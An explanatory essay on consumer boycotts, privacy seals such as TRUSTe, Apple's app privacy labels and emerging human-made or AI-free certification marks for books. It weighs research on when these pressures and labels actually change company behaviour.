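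Large percentage gains still left workers poor. The $886 annual wage that clothing and shoe exporters paid in 1996 comes to about $2.40 a day. The Clean Clothes Campaign's *We are not machines* (2002) described small steps forward for Indonesian workers making Nike and Adidas goods, but found that poverty and fear still dominated their lives. Campaigners have a reason to emphasize what remains to be done, but their finding is compatible with the wage study, which measured pay but not union rights, overtime or how supervisors treated workers. Companies made their largest concessions where improvements cost little and were easy to check.

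The Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, list the responses as a higher minimum wage, voluntary audits and a growing reluctance among retailers to use small subcontractors. As in Indonesia, a local law changed alongside the brands' own policies, and small factories were the most likely to lose business.

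### How often companies give in

*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King 2008) covers boycotts of publicly traded companies, as reported in five leading American newspapers between 1990 and 2005. Of 144 companies, 53 (37%) conceded to the boycotters' demands, according to NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Earlier researchers had put the concession rate for prominent boycotts at a quarter or more.

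In King's follow-up study of the same period, 23% of the boycotts had religious motives, such as objections to sex and violence on television. Racial discrimination accounted for 13%, environmental concerns for 11% and labour issues for 10%.

The concessions also varied. In 2001 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called for a boycott of Toyota over an advertisement that showed a Black man with the company's logo in gold on his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and announced that it would spend 35% more with minority-owned businesses. When a Christian group boycotted Burger King in 1990 for sponsoring television programmes the group disliked, the company bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for traditional values on television. Withdrawing or buying an advertisement costs far less than changing how a factory or plantation works, so the 37% is a poor guide to how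 often boycotts change production.

King found that companies were most likely to concede when newspapers covered the boycott heavily, and that coverage had a stronger effect on companies whose reputation had recently declined. Companies whose sales had been falling were no more likely to concede than others. King concluded that managers fear boycotts mainly because they can damage the company's reputation, and that a company the public already admires can refuse without much harm.

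King tested whether companies that were already losing sales were more likely to concede, but did not measure the sales that boycotts took away. Some companies may therefore have given in because customers left. Still, the sales result suggests that campaigners who look for a financially weak target may be looking for the wrong kind of weakness.

Press coverage could also be partly a sign of a strong case, as well as a cause of a boycott's success. In 1996, two campaign groups called for a boycott of Mitsubishi after news that it had tolerated sexual harassment. A scandal like that attracts reporters and embarrasses managers, who might have made changes without a boycott.

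### The boycotts that newspapers missed

King's sample includes only boycotts that at least one of the five newspapers reported. Most boycotts probably get no such coverage, and those that fail to interest a newspaper are unlikely to interest the company. The success rate in the sample is therefore higher than the rate for all boycotts, but nobody knows by how much, because the number of boycotts the newspapers ignored is unknown.

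Suppose activists announced 1,000 boycotts, newspapers reported 144 of them, and 53 of those succeeded. If only 2% of the other 856 succeeded, that would add 17 successes, and the success rate would be 7% for all the boycotts, compared with 37% for the reported ones.

Success can also get a boycott into the newspapers, because a quiet campaign makes a story if the company changes its policy but not if the company ignores it. King reduced a related problem in the follow-up study by counting only articles that appeared before any concession, but a sample built from newspapers will still tend to overrepresent small victories.

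King defended the method by arguing that a boycott nobody hears about is unlikely to affect anyone. That is reasonable for a study of why some reported boycotts do better than others. But someone deciding whether to start a boycott also needs to know how likely it is to be reported, which the 37% figure does not account for.

### Share prices

King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, examined how investors reacted to 133 boycotts. Share prices move for many reasons, so King estimated how each company's shares normally followed the market, using 239 days before the boycott, and then calculated

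*abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)*

where *a* and *b* describe the company's usual behaviour. If a company's shares typically rise by 1.2% when the market rises by 1%, and on such a day they rise by only 0.7%, the abnormal return is −0.5%. King added up the abnormal returns for the day of the announcement and the day after, leaving out cases in which the company had other important news.

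The companies' market value fell by 0.46% on average, or about $92 million for a company worth $20 billion. Managers would notice a loss of that size, but results varied so widely between companies that few could have told it apart from an ordinary bad day. Large companies lost more than small ones. Companies ranked high in *Fortune* magazine's list of the most admired lost less at first, but newspapers then gave them about four times as much further coverage as unranked companies.

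The campaigners' own methods made no detectable difference to the first fall in the share price, but they did affect coverage. Boycotts run by the largest organisations got roughly ten times as many follow-up articles as those run by informal groups, and a celebrity's support multiplied the number by about four. However, the average boycott got only 0.6 follow-up articles across the five newspapers in six months, and none got more than six.

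The effect of press coverage seemed to accumulate. Each earlier article was associated with a further fall of 0.63 percentage points in the share price the next time a newspaper mentioned the boycott. With an average amount of earlier coverage the shares did not fall, but with the maximum they fell by 2.8%. Newspapers keep writing about boycotts that are going badly for the company, so part of this relationship probably exists because a company's trouble leads to more coverage. Most boycotts in the sample dropped out of the news almost as soon as they began.

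### What customers did

Newer studies use purchase records, which show whether shoppers stopped buying after a boycott call. In July 2020 the head of Goya, a Latin American food brand, praised President Trump. Trump's opponents called for a boycott, and his supporters responded with a buycott. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu, 2022) found that Goya's sales went up, although the boycott got more attention on social media and in the press. Sales rose by 56% in heavily Republican counties and did not fall much in heavily Democratic ones. Latino shoppers, who are Goya's main customers and tend to vote Democratic, did not significantly cut back. The increase disappeared within three weeks.

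A likely reason for the imbalance is that people who had never bought Goya beans could easily start but had no purchases to stop, while loyal customers would have had to give up a product they liked. Goya could not take back its chief executive's remark, and it moved to restrain his public statements only in January 2021, six months later. Lost sales can't explain that decision, because the boycott had not caused any.

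Tesla had the opposite experience. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) used monthly registrations of new vehicles in each American county to estimate how Elon Musk's politics had affected the company's sales. From October 2022, when Musk bought Twitter, Tesla's sales in Democratic counties began to diverge from those in Republican ones. An ageing range of cars should have hurt sales in both, so the paper attributed the divergence to Musk. It estimated that without this effect Tesla would have sold 1 to 1.26 million more vehicles up to April 2025, an increase of 67 to 83%. Tesla therefore lost 40 to 45% of the sales it would otherwise have made. Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025) reported an estimate that monthly sales would have been about 150% higher by the first quarter of 2025, which implies a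 loss of 60%.

The exact figure is uncertain. Democrats are much more likely to buy electric cars, so new electric models from rivals may also have taken more of Tesla's sales in Democratic counties. The researchers tried to allow for this competition, and even half the estimated loss would be larger than the loss from any other boycott described here. Other carmakers' electric and hybrid sales rose by 17 to 22% as a result of Tesla's losses.

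Yet Musk became more politically active as the losses grew, donating some $300 million to Republican campaigns in 2024 and then leading the Trump administration's cost-cutting department. Tesla lost more customers than any other company in these studies and conceded the least. Many of those customers were not following an organised boycott with a list of demands. Musk also had far more control over Tesla's response than an ordinary chief executive would, and he evidently cared more about other things than about sales.

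Tesla's losses were exceptional. Danye Wang, Svenja Dube and Hye Seung Lee used records of store visits and card payments from 2018 to 2020 to measure how customers of more than 500 companies responded to press reports of bad environmental or social conduct. The effect was often less than one store visit a day and almost always disappeared within six weeks, according to the Tippie College of Business' *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* (2026). In many places new customers replaced those who left. Most of the reports did not come with a call to boycott, so an organised campaign might have a larger effect.

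Wang named Target and Budweiser as exceptions. Budweiser backed away from a marketing partnership with a transgender influencer after conservatives boycotted it. Target reduced some of its merchandise under pressure from anti-LGBTQ groups, then lost shoppers who supported LGBTQ rights, and its sales have not recovered. On an issue that divides customers, a company that gives in to one boycott may start another, which gives it a reason to wait. King has also suggested that a company might do better to wait out a boycott than to respond, according to Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, because activists on both sides are targeting more companies and the public may not be able to pay attention to all of them.

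### What a boycott needs

The evidence is strongest for press coverage, which King found predicted both concessions and falls in share prices. Press coverage also favours campaigns against one well-known company over those against a whole industry.

Media coverage works only if the company cares about its reputation, still has some of it to lose, and is unsure of keeping it. The companies King studied were most likely to concede when their reputations had recently declined. Campaigners who object to an obscure supplier therefore have to target the companies that buy from it, as they did with the shoe brands.

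King did not test whether specific demands help, so the case for them rests on comparing individual campaigns. "Pay the legal minimum" and "stop setting nets on dolphins" were demands that a manager could meet and a reporter could check. People angry with Goya or Tesla mostly objected to what a person had said or supported, and there was no obvious point at which the company could call the matter settled. Demands also need to be affordable. Doubling wages that make up a few percent of a shoe's cost is a much smaller request than asking a company to give up its main product.

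The evidence that easy switching helps boycotts succeed is mixed, though one would expect it to matter most. Tesla's buyers had other electric cars to choose from, and a drinker can replace one beer with another from the same shelf. In *Do boycotts against McDonald's and Starbucks work?* (Mello-Klein, 2023), the marketing professor Yakov Bart argues that boycotts are less likely to succeed against companies with a lot of market power. But Nike improved pay while its market share grew, and Tesla's losses did not change Musk's behaviour. Easy switching probably helps mainly by making the threat believable. It is the condition that the 2026 boycott of OpenAI meets most obviously, since anyone can open a rival chatbot in a minute.

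## Privacy seals on websites

From 1997, websites could pay for a privacy seal, a logo meant to show that they handled personal data properly. Shoppers can't see what a website does with their email address, whereas reporters could visit the factories that made Nike's shoes. These seals are the older labels most similar to the new certificates for AI companies, because both concern what a software company does out of sight.

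### What TRUSTe offered

In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, found that 92% of a broad sample of American commercial websites collected personal information, but only 14% disclosed anything about what they did with it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and CommerceNet, an industry consortium, founded the first privacy seal, TRUSTe. The companies behind it hoped that private certification would spare them a privacy law. According to *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online*, by FTC staff members Landesberg and Mazzarella (1999), TRUSTe opened in June 1997 and had more than 500 member sites two years later.

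At first a site qualified for TRUSTe's seal by having a privacy policy, whatever its terms. From December 1998 it also had to tell visitors what data it collected, give them some choice over how it used the data, let them see their own records, and keep those records secure. TRUSTe told the FTC that it checked for changes in members' privacy statements and planted traceable entries in their databases to see whether they honoured requests for removal. It could also send outside auditors if it suspected a breach.

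The websites paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year. According to Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), TRUSTe in practice relied mainly on users' complaints and sites' reports about themselves. It revoked two certificates in its first ten years. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. In 2004 it cleared a company called Gratis Internet, which New York's attorney general later found had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users after promising not to.

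### Testing half a million sites

Benjamin Edelman, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied whether sites with a seal were safer than sites without one. He checked about half a million of the most visited websites, as ranked by a large American internet provider, against the member lists of TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, a rival seal run by the Better Business Bureaus.

The safety ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software entered a different email address in every form it found and counted the messages that later arrived at each address. It also used isolated virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware. Edelman counted a site as untrustworthy if SiteAdvisor rated it badly for problems such as junk mail, harmful software, scams or links to other bad sites.

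| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were therefore more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The gap remained when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type. Sites that offer downloads or sign-up forms have more ways to fail the test, so he also compared only those sites. His estimates imply that, within this group, sealed sites were about one and a half times as likely to be untrustworthy as unsealed ones, a smaller but still statistically significant gap.

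TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy. The first point is fair, since TRUSTe's rules let a site send its users unlimited email. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But SiteAdvisor tested sites with and without seals the same way, so strictness alone wouldn't explain why the sealed sites did worse. Edelman also cites a 2002 study by Robert LaRose and Nora Rifon, who read the privacy policies of 200 sites and found that certified sites' policies allowed more invasive data collection than those of uncertified sites.

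### Why bad sites wanted the seal

Suppose there are 1,000 online shops, 50 of which sell their customers' addresses to spammers, and a seal costs $2,000 a year. Most of the 950 honest shops are well known and would gain only $500 a year from the seal, but 95 are new and would gain $3,000. The dishonest shops would also gain $3,000, because they profit from both the purchase and the address of each extra customer.

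If the certifier checks only that a shop has a privacy policy, the 95 new honest shops and all 50 dishonest ones will join. About a third of the shops with the seal will then be dishonest, and none of the shops without it will be. Economists call it adverse selection when an offer attracts the participants it should keep out.

Now suppose the certifier places test orders under invented names and expels any shop if spam arrives for the name used there. To keep the seal, a dishonest shop would have to give up the $20,000 a year it might earn from selling addresses, so it stays out and every shop with the seal is honest. But the certifier's income falls from $290,000 to $190,000, and it has to pay for the test orders. A certifier funded by its members' fees therefore loses money in the short run by being strict.

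Edelman showed that a seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to carry it than untrustworthy ones. Among the sites he studied, 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones.

If users understood this, they would ignore the seal and sites would stop paying for it. Edelman attributes the seal's survival to users learning slowly. TRUSTe's early members included reputable companies, and worse sites that joined later could benefit from the trust those companies had earned. The membership lists are consistent with this explanation. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 2.2% of 319 members a year later and 3.4% of 1,554 members in January 2006. However, Edelman had to judge past members by their recent behaviour, and the earliest lists are too short to be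 strong evidence.

### The stricter seal

BBBOnLine also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year, so charging fees can't be the whole reason TRUSTe failed. To get BBBOnLine's privacy seal, a site had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and follow about three dozen privacy rules. Local bureaus knew the businesses near them, which TRUSTe's small staff did not.

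Only three of BBBOnLine's 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the rate for uncertified sites. Sites with the seal look more trustworthy than those without it, but the difference is small enough to be chance. BBBOnLine reported issuing only 631 of these privacy certificates, had a backlog of applications and eventually closed the programme to newcomers. Its separate "reliability" seal, which involved less scrutiny, had about 50,000 members, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy.

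### The yearly reviews that did not happen

TRUSTe's published rules required every member to be recertified each year. According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc.* (2015), TRUSTe skipped the review in more than 1,000 instances between 2006 and January 2013. During those years, a site could display the seal on the basis of a review more than a year old.

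The agency also accused TRUSTe of misleading people about its own status. TRUSTe became a for-profit company in July 2008, but it kept recertifying members whose privacy policies called it a non-profit, using wording that TRUSTe had written for them. Some of those policies stayed up until late 2013.

The FTC announced a settlement in November 2014 and made it final the following March. TRUSTe paid $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing. The order forbade it to misrepresent its checks or its corporate status, and required more detailed reports on its certification of sites under the children's online privacy law. The payment came to less than $200 for each skipped review, or about what 25 members would pay in a year at the top rate. The two charges concerned TRUSTe's statements about itself, and neither held it responsible for what certified sites had done with personal data.

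### Apple's privacy labels

Since December 2020, Apple has required developers submitting new or updated apps to its App Store to fill in a privacy label, which lists the data the app collects and why. The label is weaker than a seal because the developer writes it, and Apple warned in small print from the start that the information "has not been verified by Apple".

Within weeks, Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post checked a couple of dozen apps and found more than a dozen labels misleading or wrong (Fowler 2021, *I checked Apple's new privacy 'nutrition labels.' Many were false*). One game marked "Data Not Collected" was sending information to Facebook and Google. After Fowler's inquiries, the makers of the game Match 3D and the social network Rumble corrected their labels, and the broadcaster PBS changed how its children's app communicated with Google. Two committee leaders in the House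 of Representatives wrote to ask Apple to make the labels more reliable.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test in *Lalaine*. Their software operated iPhone apps automatically, recorded what data left the phone and compared it with each app's label. Of 5,102 apps, 3,423 (67%) had labels that broke Apple's rules, mostly by leaving out data the app collected. This share overstates the problem in the store as a whole, since the researchers concentrated on apps that handled sensitive data or whose labels contradicted their privacy policies.

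Many of the errors were probably honest. Developers use other companies' code in their apps, for advertising or notifications, and often don't know what data it collects. The researchers examined 18 guides that suppliers of such code had written to help developers with their labels, and found 14 incomplete, wrong or vague. But 347 developers had labelled data as needed for the app to function when the app was using it for advertising, which is harder to excuse.

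Publishing these results did little to improve the labels of apps that nobody had named. *Because I didn’t touch these and even don’t know why I should* (Alsahdi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) followed 926,240 apps from July 2021 to October 2024 and found that fewer than 6% ever changed their labels. Among labels whose broad categories changed, 11,596 moved closer to the app's own privacy policy and 9,942 moved further away. Updates became more common after Apple announced in 2023 that it would introduce privacy manifests, which help developers see what data third-party code in their apps collects. Some developers took Apple's approval of an app as confirmation that its label was correct.

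More recent tests of label accuracy have produced mixed results. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) found under-reporting on nearly all of the App Store labels it examined, though it compared them with privacy policies, which developers often write more broadly than an app needs. *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026) recorded the traffic of 2,441 Spanish apps on Google's store and found that labels broadly matched what the apps did. Users have no way to tell which unverified labels are accurate.

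### Did seals make websites publish their policies?

Defenders of the seals can point out that early websites disclosed almost nothing, and that joining a seal programme forced a site to publish a policy. Disclosure spread quickly. In the broad 1998 sample, 14% of sites disclosed something about their use of data. In a random sample of busy sites in early 2000, 88% did, and 62% had a full privacy policy. Differences between the samples may explain part of the increase, but it is too large for them to explain all of it.

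The seals can't have directly caused much of the growth in disclosure. FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) reports that only about 8% of the sites in the random sample displayed a seal. Even if all of those sites had published their policies solely to get the seal, most of the growth would remain unexplained. Seals were more common among the busiest sites, at 45%, but 71% of the busiest sites were already disclosing something in 1998, when the seals were new.

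The threat of a law is a better explanation. In 1998 the FTC told Congress that self-regulation was not yet working, and more than eighty companies and trade associations formed an alliance that year to promote privacy policies. The seal programmes adapted the alliance's guidelines, so the programmes may have helped spread a common idea of what a policy should cover.

The seals also helped companies delay legislation. In 1999 the FTC called them an encouraging development and gave self-regulation more time. A year later it found that only 20% of sampled sites that collected personal data at least partly met all four of its basic principles (notice, choice, access and security). A majority of the commissioners then asked Congress to legislate. Any delay the seals caused also harmed visitors to the 92% of sites without one.

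### What would have prevented the failure

TRUSTe needed to test what sites did with data instead of asking them. The methods were available. SiteAdvisor used throwaway email addresses across hundreds of thousands of sites, and TRUSTe itself had described planting entries in members' databases. Automated tests would also have avoided BBBOnLine's backlog. The software that Xiao and colleagues built took about three minutes per app. In a trial, it found only about 60% of the problems that human testers found, and about one in ten of its alarms was false. It would therefore work better for choosing which apps to inspect than for deciding which ones had broken the rules.

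Better tests would not have helped with practices that the standard allowed. TRUSTe would also have had to limit junk mail and unwanted software, or make clear to visitors that its seal did not cover them.

The certifier also needs a reason to run the tests and act on the results. Edelman suggested making certifiers liable for negligent certifications and requiring them to publish the complaints they receive, so that outsiders could see that 3,416 complaints had led to no changes. Charging applicants the same fee whether they pass or fail would reduce the temptation to pass them, though a certifier would still want them back the next year. Liability seems the most promising of these, because a bad member would cost the certifier more than its fee. It would also make certification more expensive, so some honest small sites would go without a seal.

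## Human-made and AI-free marks

A human-made mark states that the creator of a work used no generative AI (software that produces text, pictures or sound on request) or had only limited help from it. Certifying books as written by people is harder than certifying websites, because nobody can reliably tell from a finished text whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. TRUSTe could have tested what its members' websites did, though it mostly chose not to. In March 2026 BBC News counted at least eight schemes offering human-made labels, according to PetaPixel's *The Race to Find a Universal ‘No AI’ Logo is On*. Some companies make the claim without any scheme. The publisher Faber and Faber stamps some of its books "Human Written", and the 2024 horror film *Heretic* carried a notice that its makers had used no generative AI.

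### How the schemes check a claim

Anyone can download a badge from human-made.it for free. Its terms require that a person made the work, and visitors can report misuse through a form, but nobody checks the work before the badge is used. Another badge, Not By AI, is open to creators who estimate that people made at least 90% of their content, its makers told Website Planet.

The Authors Guild, an association of American writers, began certifying its members' books as Human Authored in January 2025. In March 2026 it opened the certification to any author published in the United States, according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Opens Human Authored Certification to All U.S. Authors and Publishers* (2026). The author signs a licence agreement promising that a person wrote the text. The Guild does not examine the manuscript, but it lists the title in a public database with a unique number.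 Non-members pay $10 a title and prove their identity to an outside company. An author needs special permission to certify more than ten titles a year, which should keep out people who publish chatbot books in bulk.

Proudly Human, an Australian scheme founded by the country's former chief scientist, Alan Finkel, examines the manuscripts it certifies. The author signs a declaration and uploads the manuscript, and software assesses whether a person wrote it. Schwartz visited the company's office in February and reports in *My Certified Organic, Biodynamic, Wildcrafted, Cold-pressed, Unfiltered Novel* (2026) that it would not disclose how the software works, in case people learned to fool it. BriefGlance's *Human-Certified* (2026) describes an identity check, analysis with several AI detectors, and later audits, mainly to catch e-books altered with AI after certification. The price was $99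 when Schwartz visited. In April, BriefGlance reported a price of $10 for a first book.

Books By People, a British company, sells membership to publishers instead of authors. It says its reviewers consider the manuscript's history, accounts of how the author created the book, and what it calls "signature analysis". In Publishers Weekly's *Frankfurt Book Fair 2025 Identity Stamps* (2025), co-founder Esme Dennys said the company had rejected AI detectors because they make mistakes and are too easy to fool. She wants to create a market for "organic literature", like the one for organic food.

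The newest schemes include one with an obvious conflict of interest. In November 2026 Press Gazette, which covers the news business, announced that it might be the first news outlet independently verified as human-made. Software checks its articles and images for signs of AI before publication. But the certificate comes from MadeByHumans, which Press Gazette runs as a joint venture with a company called Flip-Pay, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Press Gazette says it may be first verified ‘human-made’ news outlet*. In the United States, the owner of a certification mark can lose it by certifying goods it makes itself. A joint venture might count as a separate owner, but few readers would call it independent. (The picture at the top of Abu-Fadel's article is credited to ChatGPT.)

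### How many have joined

More than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles with the Authors Guild by March 2026. The Society of Authors, a trade union for British writers, launched its own Human Authored scheme that month at the London Book Fair. By September the scheme had over 1,400 authors and more than 2,000 books, according to Dillon's *Human Authored* (2026). The Writers' Union of Canada, which has almost 3,000 members, followed in late November.

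These numbers are respectable for writers' associations but small for the book trade. Publishers have been able to buy American certificates in bulk since March 2026, but the publishing journalist Jane Friedman, in *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification*, saw little sign that they were eager to. Proudly Human's announcements have mostly been of its first publisher (Quibble, a small Swiss platform), first journalist and first podcast (Proudly Human, 2026). It has also certified *Maps of Hope*, a collection of Pope Leo XIV's early speeches and messages on education and AI.

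### Spelling, research and editing

All the main schemes allow spellcheckers, since a mark that banned them would exclude nearly everyone who writes on a computer. The schemes differ more on how an author may use AI before and after writing a sentence.

| Use of AI | Human Authored (US) | Proudly Human | human-made.it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Research | Allowed | Allowed | No specific rule |
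| Brainstorming and outlining | Only at a very high level | Early brainstorming allowed | No generative AI in the creative process |
| Rewriting sentences | Not allowed, beyond a trifling amount | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The Authors Guild based the limit on AI use in its Human Authored certification on the policy of the US Copyright Office, which will not protect more than a trifling amount of AI-generated text. The Guild's first terms let authors use AI for "researching, brainstorming, outlining". Authors complained that an outline can be detailed enough to contain most of the creative work, and the Guild deleted "brainstorming" and "outlining" from the definition, as it explained in its *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms*.

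The problem remains because the definition still covers only the text. The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* places using AI to develop characters and plot outside the "spirit" of the mark, even if the book contains no AI-generated sentences. But an author who took a plot from a chatbot and wrote every sentence personally would seem to meet the definition. The owner of an American certification mark cannot legally refuse someone who meets its standard, so the Guild might struggle to turn that author away. The Canadian scheme permits AI for research and outlining, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026), so books with the same words on the cover can be held to different rules.

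Other schemes have used percentages, which are clearer, but a reader who sees a badge in a shop can't tell whether its threshold is 50%, 90% or close to 100%. Authortegrity, an early project, planned to count a book as human-authored if people had created at least 50% of it, according to Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?*. Its founder also ran a book design service that had just announced it would use generative AI in its covers unless authors opted out.

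Honest authors may not know whether their books qualify as AI-free. One commenter on Friedman's article described a manuscript that had been in the works for years, with several drafts and an outside editor. The writer of such a book could be unsure whether the editor used AI or whether a chatbot fixed a paragraph in the third draft. Austrian publishers concluded that an AI-free sticker was unworkable and instead adopted a model contract that requires disclosure of AI use. In a contract, an author can give a longer answer than yes or no.

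### What a detector can prove

AI detectors are programs that estimate how likely it is that a model wrote a text. Pew Research Center used one called Open Pangram to measure how much of the web was AI-written. The result was around 1% even for pages from before AI use was common, which Pew attributed to the detector misclassifying human writing. Finkel and his chief executive told Schwartz that their own system is right 99% of the time, which would be about the same error rate.

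An AI detector with a 1% error rate would serve readers well but wrongly reject some honest authors. Suppose 10,000 authors apply for a mark and 1,000 of them let a chatbot write much of the book. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of the honest authors and catches 90% of the others would certify 8,910 honest books and 100 dishonest ones. Only about 1% of the certified books would be dishonest, compared with 10% of the applications, but the certifier would also have refused 90 honest authors. At that rate, the Guild would have wrongly rejected about 50 of its first 5,000 titles. The real number might be lower, because a book gives a detector more text to judge than a web page does. Still, an association of writers has good reason not to test its own members this way.

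An author can lose far more from a false accusation of using AI than from a missing logo. In 2026 Jerry Falade's first crime novel drew a two-book offer, reported at more than $2 million, from Minotaur, an imprint of Macmillan. Readers of the manuscript then began saying it looked like AI. *You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (Illingworth, 2026) recounts that Falade's agents withdrew the novel within days because they could no longer establish how it had been written. Falade denies using AI. A declaration of the kind the Guild accepts would hardly have helped, since it would have repeated his denial.

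Outsiders also can't check a secret detector, and its makers have an interest in describing it favourably. In the test they described to Schwartz, one philosopher submitted an essay of his own and one by Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which he had trained at length to imitate him. The system told the two essays apart, but a random guess would have had a 50% chance of doing so.

### Drafts and promises

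When the finished text can't show whether a person wrote it, the drafts might. Books By People reviews a manuscript's history, and Illingworth advises writers to keep a record of their work in case they need it. Such records protect honest authors from casual suspicion better than they stop determined cheats. The founder of WritersLogic, a company that sells a way of recording the writing process, commented on Friedman's article that nearly every writer would rely on drafts as proof, but that anyone can fake revisions. A chatbot can produce a rough first version and four improved ones as easily as a final text. Even a record of each keystroke shows only that somebody typed the words, and they could have been copying from another screen.

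The mark therefore depends on authors' promises. Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, argues that lying is risky because an author who does so breaks a contract, infringes a trademark and may commit consumer fraud, with possible damages in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Guild also points out that publishers rely on similar promises in every book contract, for instance that the work is original. But a plagiarist can expect the author of the copied book, or one of its readers, to recognise it eventually, while a passage that a chatbot wrote for one customer has no original author or earlier readers who could recognise it.

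As with the Indonesian minimum wage, deterrence depends on both the chance of getting caught and the size of the penalty. Suppose the mark would bring a dishonest author $500 in extra sales and losing a lawsuit would cost $200,000. Lying is then profitable if the chance of losing is below one in 400. The Guild knows of no reliable test for AI text, so the chance may well be lower. However, a court could order an author to hand over chat records once someone had grounds to sue.

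Rasenberger is probably right that the fee, identity check and annual limit deter scammers, who make money by publishing many cheap books quickly. Friedman, who is a Guild member and has a marketing partnership with it, is more worried about ordinary authors who use AI and don't admit it. After talking to small presses that had run their authors' manuscripts through a detector, she guessed that 25 to 50% of nonfiction works now contain some AI-generated or AI-assisted text. Her estimate is based on a few conversations and includes AI help that the mark allows.

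If the mark doesn't sell books, an author who used a chatbot has no reason to lie to get it, so its low value may currently protect it from false claims. Edelman's early lists of TRUSTe members looked clean too, but worse sites joined once the seal had a good reputation. A human-made mark that readers came to value would face the same pressure, and its certifier, unlike TRUSTe, couldn't respond by running better tests. *'Human-First' Needs More Than Just a Checkbox* (2026), a guest post on Hypebot, makes a similar case about music, arguing that anti-AI labels need an independent certifier because creators' own statements won't be enough.

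### The American trademark register

GleanMark, a company that sells trademark search software, counted ten American applications since 2023 for marks containing the exact phrase "certified human". None had been registered by August 2026, according to GleanMark's *You can brand humanity. You can't certify it yet* (2026). Two applicants had abandoned theirs by not answering the trademark office, and one was appealing a final refusal. Only four of the ten had applied for a certification mark, and the other six had applied for an ordinary trademark, though they described a service that certifies other people's work.

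Benjamin Clifford filed two applications for the same three words on 13 May 2025. His application to use them as a clothing brand has moved steadily towards registration, but his application to use them to certify that creative works were made by people has stalled. GleanMark says the office wants a standard and a method of auditing it, and that "certified human" has neither. It contrasts this with "Certified Humane", a farm animal welfare mark that has been registered since 2009 and uses inspectors.

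That explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. The office often suspends an application while it deals with an earlier one for a similar mark, so some of the ten may be waiting for others in the group. The Authors Guild's scheme also has no audit. The Guild's launch announcement, *AG Launches Human Authored Certification to Preserve Authenticity in Literature*, said that registration would follow. In March 2026 Rasenberger still described it as pending, but the Guild's FAQ now calls Human Authored a registered certification mark. If the FAQ is right, the office accepted signed promises as a form of control. Another mark for books, "Human Certified Written by Real Humans", had passed every stage except registration by the end of July.

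An owner can license a mark before it is registered, as the Guild's first year shows. Registration delays matter more to small firms that hope to own the standard for everyone. They also suggest that several competing labels will remain in use for some time.

### What readers say and what they do

*Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2024) reports that 51 of 70 survey participants (72.9%) said they would pay more for human-made work. Most participants were students, and the survey included only people who regularly looked at digital creative work. Before answering the yes-or-no question about paying more, they saw samples of human and AI art with signs of the effort involved, and rated statements such as that AI art lacks emotional depth.

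Respondents didn't have to name an amount or spend anything, and the earlier questions made the expected answer fairly obvious. Even as a measure of opinion, 51 out of 70 is consistent with anywhere from about 60 to 80% of a population saying yes, and these 70 people weren't a random sample of buyers. The same caution applied to fair trade coffee, where a supermarket experiment with real prices gave more mixed results than the coffee survey did.

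Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, tested how an author label affects people's opinion of a story. They had Claude write two stories of about 200 words each. Each participant read one, with a line above it naming a human author or an AI system, or with no author line. Because each story's text was the same in every condition, any difference in its ratings had to come from the label or from chance. The researchers analyzed responses from 254 people, after excluding those who forgot the stated author or failed a question about the story.

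| Label on the story | Average rating (1 to 7) | Typical guess at time spent writing |
|---|---|---|
| Human author | 4.72 | 148 minutes |
| AI author | 4.52 | 6 minutes |
| No author line | 4.37 | 75 minutes |

The differences in rating were small enough to be due to chance. The study rules out a large negative effect of AI writing on ratings, but it was too small to detect a modest one. The average also obscured differences between participants. Those who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the story when they thought an AI wrote it, while those who liked AI showed little or no such preference.

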